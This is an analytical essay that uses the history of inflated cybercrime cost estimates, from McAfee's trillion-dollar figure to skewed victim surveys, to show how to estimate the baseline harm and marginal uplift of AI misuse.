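# What inflated cybercrime statistics teach about estimating harm and uplift from AI misuse

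## Baseline harm, uplift and the figures they need

Cybercrime is crime committed against computers or with them, from breaking into a company's network to tricking someone out of money by email. For two decades security firms, governments and newspapers have published totals for what it costs, and these totals vary widely. *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), a review by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, collected estimates of the yearly cost to the United States alone that run from under $1 billion to more than $7 trillion. People who study the misuse of artificial intelligence now face a similar problem. Fraudsters and hackers can use AI systems, and some researchers fear that would-be makers of biological weapons can too. AI developers and governments want figures for the damage because they have to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

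The practical question is this: if an AI system makes some crime easier, how much harm does it add, and compared with what? An answer needs two quantities. *Baseline harm* is the harm that a kind of misuse would do in a given period without the AI system in question. *Marginal uplift* is what the system adds to an offender's success, speed or scale beyond the tools already available. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, combine the two in the simplest possible way:

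added harm = baseline harm × proportional increase due to AI

In an invented case, offenders send firms in some country 100,000 fake invoices a year. One in a hundred succeeds, and each success costs the victim $100,000, so the baseline harm is $100 million a year. An AI system then writes more convincing invoices, and the success rate rises by 20%, from 1% to 1.2%. The added harm is $20 million a year.

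If the system also lets offenders send 50% more invoices, the two effects multiply (1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8) and the added harm is $80 million. But offenders also need bank accounts to move the money. If the accounts they control can take only 1,100 payments a year, the harm can rise by at most $10 million, however good the invoices are. A step that limits a crime in this way is a *bottleneck*, and a test of invoice writing alone would not reveal it.

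An error in either input produces a proportional error in the answer. If the baseline could be anywhere from $30 million to $300 million, even a perfectly measured 20% uplift gives an added harm of between $6 million and $60 million.

Researchers use the word "uplift" for different calculations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the expected chance that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the chance without it. In the invoice case that ratio is 1.2, and subtracting 1 gives the 20% used in the formula. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) defines uplift throughout as the risk with the AI assistant minus the risk without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label, on the grounds that it implies an improvement that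 the evidence does not always support.

### Compared with what

A world without the AI system still has search engines, textbooks, criminals who sell their services, and other AI systems. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) assesses models whose weights anyone can download. Its method centres on the risk these models add beyond existing technology, such as web search, or beyond models that a company keeps on its own servers. A language model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but much of that information is already on the internet. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies that Kapoor and colleagues checked left out some part of this comparison.

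The comparison sometimes shows that the technology adds risk. People could fake sexual images with Photoshop long before image generators existed, but Kapoor and colleagues still found a considerable added risk, because a model tuned to depict a particular person lets people with no skill make such images.

Criminal services are the part of the baseline that outsiders most easily forget. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) reported that having malicious software installed on 1,000 PCs cost $130 in America and as little as $3 in China. At those prices, an AI system that helps a novice infect one American PC replaces a service worth 13 cents. The system might matter more to someone who cannot find the sellers or does not trust them, but that narrower claim needs its own evidence.

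The baseline is harder to set when other AI systems are available. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models. Each can truthfully report that its own model adds almost nothing, since an offender who lost access would switch to the other, but the two together may add a great deal. The uplift from one model and the uplift from AI as a whole therefore need separate baselines. Company rules tend to be based on something close to the first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that depends on "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", and criticizes the company for never defining "material".

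A rise in crime does not by itself show uplift from AI, because crime rises for many reasons. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, the 2019 sequel to the work of Anderson and colleagues, found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value in seven years because people were paying for more things electronically. Over the same period, fraud fell slightly as a share of all payments.

In business email compromise, an offender poses as a supplier or a chief executive and asks for a payment. Clayton (2019), in *Plus Ça Change*, a talk by the director of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, reported that the losses victims reported to the FBI rose from $226 million in 2014 to $1,298 million in 2018. This nearly sixfold rise was complete about four years before ChatGPT came out. Some of it may reflect readier reporting, as the number of complaints rose even faster. If a capable chatbot had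 appeared in 2015, a before-and-after comparison would have made it look like the cause. Such a comparison can also miss real uplift, because losses can stay flat if banks improve their defences while offenders take up AI.

### Four costs of one theft

An estimate of baseline harm also has to specify the kind of harm. Suppose a thief uses a fake bank website to get a customer's password (*phishing*), then moves $1,000 out of the customer's account. Anderson and colleagues distinguish four quantities in such a case.

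*Criminal revenue* is the $1,000 that the thief takes, before expenses. *Direct losses* are the victim's lost money and time and any damage suffered: the same $1,000, which may fall on the customer or the bank, plus the hours both spend restoring the account and the trouble of having no money in the meantime. *Indirect losses* are costs to society that no single victim bears. For instance, some people hear of such thefts and avoid online banking, so banks keep more branches and staff than they otherwise would. *Defence costs* are what everyone spends to prevent, detect and prosecute the crime, including spending on spam filters, police and firms that get fake websites taken down. Anderson and colleagues also include the nuisance of losing an important message to a filter. The total cost to society is the sum of direct losses, indirect losses and defence costs. Adding criminal revenue would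 count the stolen money twice, because direct losses already include it.

These quantities can differ greatly. Anderson and colleagues estimated global figures of $320 million a year for criminal revenue from phishing, $1 billion for the cost of securing online banking, and $10 billion for the cost of lost confidence in it.

The three figures are not quite comparable. The phishing figure is for 2007, while the two larger figures are for 2010 and cover all online banking fraud, including theft by malicious software. Adding the study's estimates for malicious software brings the criminals' takings to about $690 million, and the cost of lost confidence is still about fourteen times larger.

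Both figures are also rough. To get $320 million, researchers took the upper end of a range for the number of people who gave away their passwords (280,000 to 560,000) and multiplied it by $572, the research firm Gartner's estimate of the average identity theft victim's loss. They therefore used victims' losses to estimate thieves' takings, and by 2012 Anderson and colleagues regarded the $572 as "extremely suspect". The $10 billion is based on a survey in which 16% of people in the UK avoided online banking over security worries. The study multiplied that by the roughly $70 a year that a bank saves on each online customer, then scaled the result up to the world. I would not rely on either number, and the conclusion that one is larger than the other holds only because the gap is so large.

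For other crimes, the gap between what criminals earn and what the crime costs everyone else is wider. The network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its operators about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent over $1 billion on spam prevention. A third of that spending would still be more than a hundred times what the operators earned. For ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, Clayton put criminal revenue at $16 million for 2015 to 2017 and thought the actual losses were "several orders of magnitude higher".

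So "the cost of cybercrime" names no single quantity, and authors also draw the line between direct and indirect costs differently. When an attack stops a firm's staff from working, Anderson and colleagues would count the lost time as a direct loss, since the victim bears it. Lukosiute and colleagues list it under indirect costs, which their total leaves out. Cybercrime can also be defined broadly enough to include tax fraud, as one official European definition does when the cheat files the return online. Tax fraud alone, at a very rough $125 billion worldwide, would far exceed everything mentioned so far. Anderson and colleagues left the total off their table of estimates because they expected people to quote it without its caveats.

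The choice of category also matters for AI because the uplift and the baseline have to refer to the same one. The 20% in the invoice example is an increase in successful thefts, so it applies to direct losses. There is no reason to expect spending on spam filters to rise by 20% too. It might not change, or it might double if AI led offenders to send far more messages that nearly all failed. In that case AI would impose a cost on society even if the number of thefts didn't rise.

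### Totals from above and from below

People estimate a total in two main ways. A *top-down estimate* applies an assumed rate or growth factor to a large aggregate such as GDP. If a country produces $1 trillion a year and an analyst assumes that cybercrime costs 0.5% of that, the estimate is $5 billion; at 1% it is $10 billion. Only the assumed rate reflects anything about cybercrime, and there is no list of cases to check the result against. A *bottom-up estimate* adds up observed transactions, cases or records, one category at a time. It usually misses whatever nobody recorded, but a critic can check it item by item, as later researchers did with the $572.

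CISA firmly favored records of individual incidents over existing national totals. It judged that the totals differed too much in method, and varied too much from one edition to the next, to serve as a baseline for weighing costs and benefits. It still considered them somewhat useful as a rough check on analysts' bottom-up totals.

Most global figures combine bottom-up and top-down methods. Anderson and colleagues worked bottom-up where they could, but where they had only British data, they usually scaled it top-down, multiplying by 20 because Britain produced about 5% of world GDP. They urged "utmost caution" about this scaling.

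Adding up losses from individual incidents also has a problem when those losses are very unequal. One commercial dataset that CISA reviewed covers 1,900 incidents. The median loss, with half the incidents below it and half above, was $196,000. The mean was $19.1 million, nearly a hundred times as much, because a few incidents were enormous, the largest costing over $1 billion. Statisticians call this a *heavy-tailed distribution*, in which a few very large cases make up much of the total. A $1 billion incident adds as much to the total as about 5,000 incidents at the median, so an estimate can change dramatically depending on whether the data happen to include one.

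The same inequality affects how much harm AI can add. A system that doubled the number of small thefts might barely increase total losses, while one that helped with a single very large theft could increase them a lot. An average uplift across all attacks would describe neither case well.

### How far the precedent goes

Cybercrime is a useful precedent because most of what made it hard to count also makes AI misuse hard to count. Offenders hide, and the victim of a fraudulent email usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Losses are very unequal. Many of the sources also have an interest in the answer. Anderson and colleagues found over 100 sources of data on cybercrime, many of them from antivirus sellers or police agencies, and CISA observed that security vendors use national totals to urge customers to spend. Similarly, AI developers run many of the tests of uplift on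 their own products. Finally, people who must make decisions want a single number, whether a total for a government's security budget or a threshold for a developer's safety rule.

Even careful researchers have trouble checking each other's work. Clayton, who had spent two decades on cybercrime data, got much of it from companies under confidentiality agreements. He admitted that nobody could reproduce the resulting papers, and wrote in his slides that "this does not really look like science".

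The true harm from AI misuse could still be large. Bad methods inflated the totals for cybercrime, but nearly every count also leaves out real costs. Lukosiute and colleagues mention the distress of fraud victims and the suffering of people whom traffickers force to work in scam centres, and think that such omitted costs may well exceed the direct ones.

The analogy is weakest for biological misuse, which has almost no case record. Fraud happens every day, so there are cases to count, even if the counts are poor. With a baseline near zero, the formula stops being useful, since any percentage of zero is zero. Uplift measured as a ratio becomes infinite instead. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines uplift as a person's performance with AI divided by the same person's performance alone, and considers a novice who could not possibly make a virus unaided. Because the divisor is zero, the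 uplift is the same whether the novice's chance with AI is one in two or one in a million.

Subtraction avoids both problems, which is a good reason to prefer the approach in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A developer first estimates how long a novice would need to cause the harm without the assistant, and how many novices would be willing to spend that long. The developer then repeats the estimate for a world with the assistant, including the time needed to get around its safeguards, and takes the difference in expected harm. This works even when the baseline harm is zero. But the developer can't look up how willing people are to spend months on a biological attack in a table of past cases, and has to estimate it largely from judgement.

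## How the headline cybercrime totals were made, 2009–2026

The best-known cybercrime totals also relied on judgement for their crucial inputs. Their producers seldom published the full arithmetic, but press releases, interviews and footnotes give enough of it to show where most of the money in the totals came from.

### The trillion dollars of 2009

In March 2009 Edward Amoroso, AT&T's chief security officer, told a US Senate committee that cybercrime made more than $1 trillion a year in profit, more than drug trafficking. He credited the estimate to the FBI (Amoroso, 2009, *Statement of Edward Amoroso*).

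The FBI had published no such figure. The Register's *'Cybercrime exceeds drug trade' myth exploded* (2009) reported that Richard Stiennon, an industry analyst, had traced the comparison with drugs to a November 2005 remark by a consultant to the US Treasury. The figure then was $105 billion. The chief executive of the antivirus company McAfee repeated it in a 2007 speech, and eighteen months later almost the same sentence was circulating with a figure of $1 trillion. Estimates put the drug trade's revenue at about $400 billion.

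A security firm called Finjan "confirmed" the claim in a press release, and ITPro's *Cybercrime more profitable than drugs* reported that Finjan cited Amoroso's testimony in support. When The Register objected, Finjan replied that one network selling fake security software made $10,800 a day, which it calculated as $39.42 million a year. It argued that extrapolating this across "many thousands" of criminal operations easily gave a trillion dollars. The correct annual figure is $3.94 million, a tenth of Finjan's. A trillion dollars would take about 250,000 networks as successful as that one.

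McAfee had announced its own trillion-dollar total seven weeks before the hearing. Amoroso was referring to the money criminals made, while McAfee (2009) was referring to what companies lost worldwide, mainly in intellectual property such as designs and trade secrets. McAfee had surveyed more than 800 technology executives, who estimated that their firms had together lost $4.6 billion worth of intellectual property in 2008. Purdue University, whose researchers analysed the answers, also gave the loss as $4.6 billion in its announcement of the study, *Survey suggests economy could lead to cybercrime increase* (2009). McAfee's worldwide total was more than 200 times as large.

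Three years passed before McAfee explained the step from one number to the other. It did so to Maass and Rajagopalan (2012), who investigated the figure for the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. The survey gave an average loss of $4.6 million per firm, and McAfee multiplied an average loss by the number of similar companies in the countries it had studied. It did not say how many companies that was, but division gives a rough answer:

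$1 trillion ÷ $4.6 million per firm ≈ 217,000 firms

Each executive's answer therefore stood for more than 200 unsurveyed firms. The estimate is sound only if the surveyed firms were typical of the rest, and a few very large answers could have produced most of the average. The executives were also guessing at a loss that is hard to price, since a thief who copies a blueprint leaves the original in place and may never manage to make anything from the copy.

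A group of McAfee's technology, marketing and sales staff did the multiplication. The result appeared in the press release but not in the 31-page report it announced. Eugene Spafford, who headed the Purdue centre, told Maass and Rajagopalan he was "really kind of appalled" by the number. Jackie Rees Ulmer, also at Purdue, saw a draft of the release a few days early and raised concerns. McAfee's spokesman said nobody at Purdue had warned the company that the data could not support the total. Ross Anderson of Cambridge, a listed contributor who later led the 2012 study of cybercrime's costs, called the total's intellectual quality "below abysmal".

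By then President Obama had used the number in a May 2009 speech, saying that criminals had stolen intellectual property "worth up to $1 trillion" the year before. The government's policy review, published the same day, cited McAfee's press release for the figure. Melissa Hathaway, who ran the review, had been comfortable with the figure because it seemed to come from Purdue. She largely stopped using it after asking how McAfee had arrived at it.

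### Detica's £27 billion

The British government produced its own total in February 2011 with Detica, a consultancy that sold cyber security services and was owned by the arms company BAE Systems. Detica's *The Cost of Cyber Crime* put the cost to the UK at £27 billion a year, about 2% of GDP, with businesses bearing £21 billion of it. Unlike McAfee, Detica published an outline of its method, which shows how little of the total came from recorded crimes.

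| Item | Most likely yearly cost | What Detica multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of intellectual property | £9.2bn | Economic value of each sector by assumed rates of theft and harm |
| Industrial espionage | £7.6bn | Value of tenders and mergers by assumed rates of theft and use |
| Extortion | £2.2bn | Company turnover by assumed rates of vulnerability, attempt and success |
| Online theft from business | £1.3bn | Cash flow a sector could stand to lose by an assumed rate of attack |
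| Loss of customer data | £1.0bn to £1.4bn | Reported incidents by records lost and cost per record |
| Fraud against government | £2.2bn | Official fraud estimates, with all "criminal attacks" assumed to be online |
| Identity theft, scams and fake antivirus software | £3.1bn | Reported cases or survey rates by average cost |

The first four rows come to about £20 billion, three-quarters of the total, and all of them depend on rates of crime that Detica assumed. For intellectual property the calculation in each sector was:

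loss = value added × share due to intellectual property × proportion stolen × proportion thieves can exploit × revenue lost as a result

Value added came from the national accounts. Detica estimated the other four factors, partly from what it called anecdotal evidence. In an invented example, a sector adds £10 billion a year to the economy, a fifth of it from intellectual property. If hackers steal 10% of that property and can exploit half of what they steal, and exploitation costs the owners half the property's value, the loss is £50 million. If they steal 2% instead, the loss is £10 million. A reader could not tell from the rest of the formula which theft rate was closer to the truth.

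Detica did not publish the theft rates. *Why the Cabinet Office's £27bn cyber crime cost estimate is meaningless*, posted on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper the day the report came out, pointed out that readers couldn't tell whether the rates came from surveys of victims or from a hunch. Detica also calculated best and worst cases, using other rates it did not publish. For intellectual property, thieves took very little in the best case and most of what was worth taking in the worst. For the most likely case, Detica assumed that theft rose with the thieves' motivation, which it judged from factors such as market size and the pace of innovation.

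The uncertainty is easy to underestimate because the four guesses are multiplied together. Suppose each could plausibly be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the typical error in the product is a factor of four, which gives a range of about £2 billion to £37 billion around the £9.2 billion estimate. If all four guesses were too high or all too low by a factor of two, the product would be off by a factor of sixteen.

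The espionage estimate also ranked mining among the worst-hit sectors, at £1.6 billion a year, because mineral prices were rising and mining companies were merging a lot. Detica based this figure on the value of those mergers and an assumption about how often a spy would profit from such deals, without any count of actual spying on mining companies. Straight Statistics, a group that campaigned against misleading numbers, objected in *More eye-watering figures for cybercrime* that this amounted to "measuring motive, not crime". It also noted that Detica cited no actual case of stolen intellectual property to support the £9.2 billion figure.

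Detica acknowledged much of this, though not in its headline. It asked readers to treat the results as "a credible, illustrative guide" rather than as accurate estimates, and wrote on page 16 that the proportion of intellectual property stolen "cannot at present be measured with any degree of confidence". The government dropped these caveats at the launch. The Cabinet Office press release, *Report released into the cost of cyber crime* (2011), began by stating that the overall cost "is £27 billion per year", and added that the real impact was probably much greater. Six national newspapers carried the number, and Straight Statistics found only one reporter, at the *Guardian*, who questioned it. That reporter had asked the banks' clearing body, which expected about £50 million of online banking fraud that year and £230 million of card fraud without the card present. These crimes are recorded,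 but they differ from the ones that make up most of Detica's total. The dispute prompted the Cambridge-led study by Anderson and colleagues the following year.

### CSIS and McAfee, 2013–2020

McAfee sponsored a new global estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The first report came out in July 2013. According to The Washington Times (2013), it put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $400 billion, well under half of McAfee's $1 trillion figure, and the US cost at $24 billion to $120 billion. CSIS (2013) opened its announcement with a US cost of $100 billion, near the top of that range, and as many as 508,000 lost American jobs. A year later, it put the American job losses at up to 200,000.

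The second report, CSIS's *Net Losses* (2014), is a top-down estimate. CSIS openly assumes that cybercrime costs every country a constant share of national income, adjusted for the level of development. It collected whatever figures it could find for 51 countries, and these don't look much like a constant share. Germany's loss was 1.60% of GDP, America's 0.64%, Britain's 0.16% and Japan's 0.02%. The British share is about a twelfth of what Detica estimated.

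CSIS attributed the spread between countries mainly to differences in how they counted their losses, since it seemed improbable that some rich countries had escaped serious losses. That is a fair reason not to take Japan's low figure literally. The same caution applies to Germany's high figure, because a careless estimate can overstate losses as easily as missing data can understate them. For example, CSIS had seen one estimate of $16 billion for the European Union and another of close to $1 trillion.

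CSIS produced three global totals from these data. Scaling up from all the countries with public figures gave $375 billion, adding up regional shares of income gave $445 billion, and applying the rate of the high-income countries to the whole world gave $575 billion. CSIS wrote that "none of these approaches are satisfactory", then gave a likely cost of more than $400 billion. Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Bloomberg that such a report "probably obscures more than it informs".

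The third report, *Economic Impact of Cybercrime* (Lewis 2018), raised the range to $445–608 billion, or 0.59% to 0.80% of world GDP. Lewis checked the totals against other crimes, on the assumption that cybercrime "mirrors other criminal activities". One of these was pilferage, the petty theft that companies write off as a cost of doing business. At pilferage rates, cybercrime would cost the United States between 0.5% and 2% of national income. This is a weak check, because most estimates would fit within a fourfold range and there is no particular reason to expect state hackers to steal at the same rate as shop staff.

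The growth that Lewis reported, under the subtitle *No Slowing Down*, depends on which 2014 figures one uses as the baseline. CSIS published a range of $375 billion to $575 billion in 2014, but Lewis restated it as $345 billion to $445 billion. The new upper figure of roughly $600 billion is about 35% above the restated top but only 4% to 6% above the published one, a rise probably too small to mean anything in data this poor.

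In 2020 the series' total returned to about $1 trillion. In *The Hidden Costs of Cybercrime*, Malekos Smith and Lostri used the model from the earlier reports to estimate losses at $945 billion, then added $145 billion of worldwide spending on cybersecurity. But according to Lewis, the 2018 total already included the cost of securing networks. So either the definition changed between the two reports or the 2020 total counts some defence costs twice.

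The 2020 report also charts the "average cost" over time: $300 billion in 2013, $475 billion in 2014, $522.5 billion in 2018 and $945 billion in 2020. The first value is the bottom of a range, while the two middle values are midpoints. At face value, the chart shows cybercrime growing by 58% from 2013 to 2014, when CSIS changed its method. Malekos Smith and Lostri acknowledged that better reporting explained some of the later increase. The Record nevertheless presented three of the four values as a trend in *How Cybercrime Became a $1 Trillion Problem* (2020) and wrote that the numbers "are only going up".

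### Cybersecurity Ventures and the $10.5 trillion

A series of much higher estimates comes from Cybersecurity Ventures, a firm that publishes research and news about the security industry. It forecast that cybercrime would cost the world $6 trillion a year by 2021. The CSIS report of 2020 gave a total one-sixth as large. *McAfee Vastly Underestimates the Cost of Cybercrime*, the firm's reply, argued that no limited survey could measure global damage. This objection only partly applied, because CSIS had surveyed 1,500 companies but took its total from the older GDP model. The web page with the reply also displayed the $6 trillion forecast under the words "Just the Facts", beside the name of HPE Security, which sold security products.

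The firm's figure for 2025 is $10.5 trillion, and it takes one line to reproduce:

$6 trillion × 1.15⁴ = $10.5 trillion

The $10.5 trillion figure for 2025 is the forecast for 2021 increased by 15% a year for four years. The calculation uses no data on thefts, ransoms or repair bills from 2022 to 2025. Growth of 5% a year would have produced $7.3 trillion, and 25% would have produced $14.6 trillion. Anyone who cites $10.5 trillion in 2026 as what cybercrime cost in 2025 is treating a forecast as a measurement.

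The starting value of $6 trillion already looks doubtful beside other estimates. It is about three times the $1.6 trillion to $2.2 trillion that Lewis cited for all transnational crime in 2017, including drugs and counterfeiting. It is also 8% of the world GDP figure Lewis used, ten times the share in CSIS's own upper estimate. A broad enough definition of damage might explain some of the gap, but the number would then have little to do with what criminals take or victims lose.

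### Why the numbers last

Crime policy researchers met this problem long before the internet. In his 1971 essay *The Vitality of Mythical Numbers*, the policy analyst Max Singer examined the belief that heroin addicts in New York City stole billions of dollars' worth of property a year. People usually reached that figure by assuming that 100,000 addicts each spent $30 a day, or $1.1 billion a year in total. Since thieves sell stolen goods for about a quarter of their value, the addicts would have had to steal more than $4 billion worth. Singer then added up the property that New Yorkers actually lost to shoplifting, burglary and street theft. He found that if addicts had committed all of those thefts, they would have stolen about $330 million worth.

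Each step of the original calculation had sounded reasonable, but nobody had checked the result against a known quantity. The economist Peter Reuter returned to the subject in 1984 and found that official drug estimates still had the same problem. He argued that this was because agencies had an interest in high numbers and nobody had much reason to correct them.

Sellers of security products benefit from high estimates of cybercrime, and so do officials who want money or new laws. Keith Alexander, then head of America's National Security Agency, quoted McAfee's $1 trillion estimate in July 2012 while urging Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill. But interest alone does not determine the size of an estimate. Communications of the ACM's *Cybercrime* noted that Symantec, McAfee's closest competitor, put the worldwide cost at $110 billion, about a ninth of McAfee's figure. Both companies gained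 from public alarm, but McAfee's larger figure was repeated more widely.

Demand from the press matters too. McAfee had not planned to publish a total in 2009 but worked one out because, its spokesman told Maass and Rajagopalan, "a lot of people were asking us what was the total number". A reporter with room for one figure will choose a trillion dollars over a range with caveats, and later reporters can cite that story.

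Repetition eventually hides a figure's origin. Alexander also said that intellectual property theft cost American companies $250 billion a year, and named Symantec as the source. Maass and Rajagopalan found that Symantec had taken the number from elsewhere, and that its footnote led to a legal paper that did not contain it. The source Symantec had meant to cite pointed to a 2003 speech by the director of the FBI. The FBI denied having developed the figure and pointed to a Justice Department document that credited the US Trade Representative. That office pointed to a paper by the US Chamber of Commerce, which credited the FBI. About two weeks after Alexander's speech, a senator cited the number as Alexander's own belief.

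Critics' numbers need the same scrutiny. Stiennon, who did much to expose the $1 trillion figure, put cybercrime's profits at about $1 billion a year. The Register rightly called this "much more plausible", but it was also a guess.

### The case for a rough figure

The producers of these totals have a serious defence. Victims hide their losses or never discover them, so a count of known cases will be too low, and governments must set budgets anyway. CSIS gave the example of the hackers who broke into Google in 2010 and also took intellectual property from 34 other large companies, only one of which came forward. Lewis cited a British estimate that victims report 13% of cybercrime.

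Hidden losses make the recorded total too low, but the reporting rate alone doesn't show by how much. Dividing recorded losses by a reporting rate of 13%, which multiplies them by nearly eight, is right only if unreported crimes cost as much on average as reported ones. If people mostly fail to report small frauds, the multiplier is far too large. It may be too small if big companies conceal their worst breaches. Detica made a correction of this kind for identity theft, assuming that victims reported one case in fifteen. It had no count of intellectual property theft cases to correct.

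Whether a rough figure is better than none depends on how rough it is and how it will be used. Britain had recently announced a £650 million cyber security programme. If the programme prevented, say, 5% of losses, then by Detica's total it would save £1.35 billion a year and pay for itself in about six months. The share of GDP that CSIS later used for Britain implies losses of a little over £2 billion a year, in which case the programme would take about six years to pay for itself. A minister might reasonably approve it in both cases, but the two totals would justify very different amounts of further spending, and neither comes with evidence that would help the minister choose between them.

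A rough total can also misdirect money within the budget. At the launch, Detica's managing director said the next step was a more targeted response to theft of intellectual property and industrial espionage "in particular". Those were the largest items in the estimate and the ones for which Detica had assumed the rate of crime.

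## How one or two answers can dominate a survey of losses

In a *victim survey*, researchers ask a sample of people or firms what they lost, instead of assuming a rate of theft, and scale the answers up to the whole population, much as pollsters do before an election. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley argued that this method can fail badly for estimating losses, even though it works for votes. They concluded of the cybercrime surveys they examined that "no faith whatever can be placed in their findings".

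Much of the trouble comes from a multiplication. If 1,000 people answer on behalf of 200 million, each of them stands for 200,000 people, and every dollar a respondent claims adds $200,000 to the national total. One person who reports a loss of $50,000 therefore adds

$50,000 × 200,000 = $10 billion

even if nobody else in the sample lost a cent. A single claim of $7,500 adds $1.5 billion. In an election poll of the same size, one false answer moves the result by a tenth of a percentage point, because nobody can claim more than one vote.

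### Where the error comes in

Statisticians split the error of a survey into three parts. Let x be the true average loss in the population, y the average among the people the researchers contact, r the average among those who answer, and f(r) the average of what they report. Then

x − f(r) = (x − y) + (y − r) + (r − f(r))

The first bracket is *sampling error*, which arises when the people contacted differ from the population, perhaps by chance. The second is *non-response error*, which arises when the people who answer differ from those who refuse. The third is *response error*, the gap between what people lost and what they tell the interviewer.

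In slides for the paper, Florêncio and Herley quantify each source of error with an invented survey of gambling. Out of 230 million people, 0.1% won an average of $100 last week, so the true total is $23 million. The surveyors contact 50,000 people and happen to reach twice as many winners as they should, which raises the estimate to $46 million. Only 5,000 people answer, and winners are ten times as likely to answer, which raises the estimate to $460 million. The winners exaggerate their winnings fivefold, which raises it to $2.3 billion. Finally, one respondent falsely claims to have won $1 million. Because each respondent represents 46,000 people, this one answer adds $46 billion.

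The final estimate is about $48 billion, roughly 2,000 times the true figure, and one person's answer accounts for 95% of it. The researchers could still publish it with a margin of error of ±0.27%, because that margin covers only the part of the sampling error that is due to chance.

### Errors that do not cancel

Errors in a survey of losses are less likely to cancel out than errors in an opinion poll, because a loss can't be less than zero. Someone who lost $500 can understate it by at most $500 but can overstate it by any amount. If an interviewer types $5,000 by mistake, nine other victims who each lost $500 would have to report no loss to bring the average back.

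The word "sex" in the paper's title refers to surveys of sexual partners, where the truth is partly known. If there are equal numbers of men and women, both must have the same average number of heterosexual partners, but in repeated surveys, men report three to nine times as many as women do. The sociologist Martina Morris found in 1993 that the discrepancy almost disappears among the 90% of respondents who report fewer than 20 partners. Most of it comes from a few men who report very large, round numbers. If a man who has had 50 partners claims 100, 16 men with the median number would have to report half their true number to cancel out his error.

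Honest guesses can also produce a misleading average. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many assaults Switzerland had recorded in 2006. The true number was 9,272 and the average first guess was 135,051. The average was too high on all six questions, by between 59% and 1,357%, because a minority of guesses were enormous. Francis Galton had preferred the median for this reason a century earlier, objecting that the average gives "cranks" a vote "in proportion to their crankiness" (Kao, 2018).

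The median can also be wrong, though. In the Zurich experiment, it was too low on all six questions, by up to 61%. *Crowd control*, a later study of group estimates, also notes that people tend to underestimate large quantities. Victims usually know more about their own losses than students know about assaults in Switzerland, but some survey questions are about things victims can only guess. In the identity theft survey described below, for example, the main question about money was how much the thief had obtained.

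Florêncio and Herley go too far in concluding that the bias is "always upward". People also forget losses, hide them or never notice them, and enough of these false zeros can outweigh a few exaggerations. *Measuring Wealth with Survey Data* (Avery, Elliehausen and Kennickell, 1986) mentions studies that checked people's answers about their savings. The reported totals were substantially too low, mainly because people left out whole accounts.

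### How concentrated the losses are

How far a wrong answer can distort the estimate depends on how unequal the losses are. Florêncio and Herley model losses with a Pareto distribution, which is commonly used for wealth. Above some minimum, the number of people with a loss of size x is proportional to x^(−α). The average loss is finite only if α is greater than 2, and the closer α is to 2, the more unequal the losses are.

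In this model, the share of people who lost more than x times the minimum is x^(−(α−1)), and their share of all the money is x^(−(α−2)). Eliminating x gives the share W of total losses that falls on the worst-hit fraction P:

W = P^((α−2)/(α−1))

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a widely used introduction, gives the formula. For American household wealth, α is about 2.32, so the exponent is 0.32 ÷ 1.32 = 0.242, and the richest 1% hold 0.01^0.242, or 33%, of the wealth. A random sample of 1,000 households contains about ten of these, and a third of the estimate depends on what those ten report. The richest 1% of that 1% hold about a third of that 1%'s wealth, and nine out of ten such samples will include none of them.

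The same exponent determines how slowly a sample average settles down as the sample grows. In a sample of n people, the largest loss is typically around n^(1/(α−1)) times the minimum. When α is between 2 and 3, the typical error in the sum of all the losses grows at the same rate, a rule that Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need*, sets out for the distributions that such sums approach. Dividing by n gives the typical error in the average, which is proportional to

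n^(1/(α−1)) ÷ n = n^(−(α−2)/(α−1))

At α = 2.32 the error shrinks as n^(−0.242), so halving it takes a sample 2^(1/0.242), or about 17, times as large. For a quantity that follows a bell curve, such as height, the error shrinks as n^(−0.5), so four times the sample is enough.

The table repeats these calculations for two distributions that are more unequal. The middle row is close to what Gartner found for phishing losses in 2007. The last row resembles the losses in complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center passed to the police, which had a mean of $5,580 and a median of $575.

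| α | Mean ÷ median | Share of the top 1% | Increase in sample needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.32 | 2.4 | 33% | 17 times |
| 2.13 | 4.7 | 59% | about 410 times |
| 2.05 | 10.9 | 80% | about 2 million times |

Most readers of a survey can't estimate α, but they can divide the mean by the median if the report gives both. Florêncio and Herley propose this *mean-to-median ratio* as a simple test of concentration. In their slides, they treat a ratio above 3 as a sign that a tiny fraction of respondents supplies most of the estimate. That is about right under the Pareto model, where a ratio of 3 means that the top 3% of respondents account for half the total. They also recommend discarding any estimate published without a median or some other measure of concentration, a rule that would exclude most of the surveys they looked at.

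The benchmark they give for the test contains a slip. The paper puts the mean-to-median ratio of US wealth at about 4.12, but in its own model 4.12 is the mean divided by the *smallest* value:

mean ÷ minimum = (α−1) ÷ (α−2) = 1.32 ÷ 0.32 = 4.125

The median is 2^(1/(α−1)), or 1.69, times the minimum, so the mean-to-median ratio is 4.125 ÷ 1.69, which is only 2.4.

Correcting the error strengthens their argument. They judged an identity theft survey with a ratio of about 3.75 to be roughly as concentrated as wealth, with 30% of losses in the top 1%. But the comparable ratio for wealth is 2.4, and a Pareto distribution with a ratio of 3.75 has about half of all losses in the top 1%.

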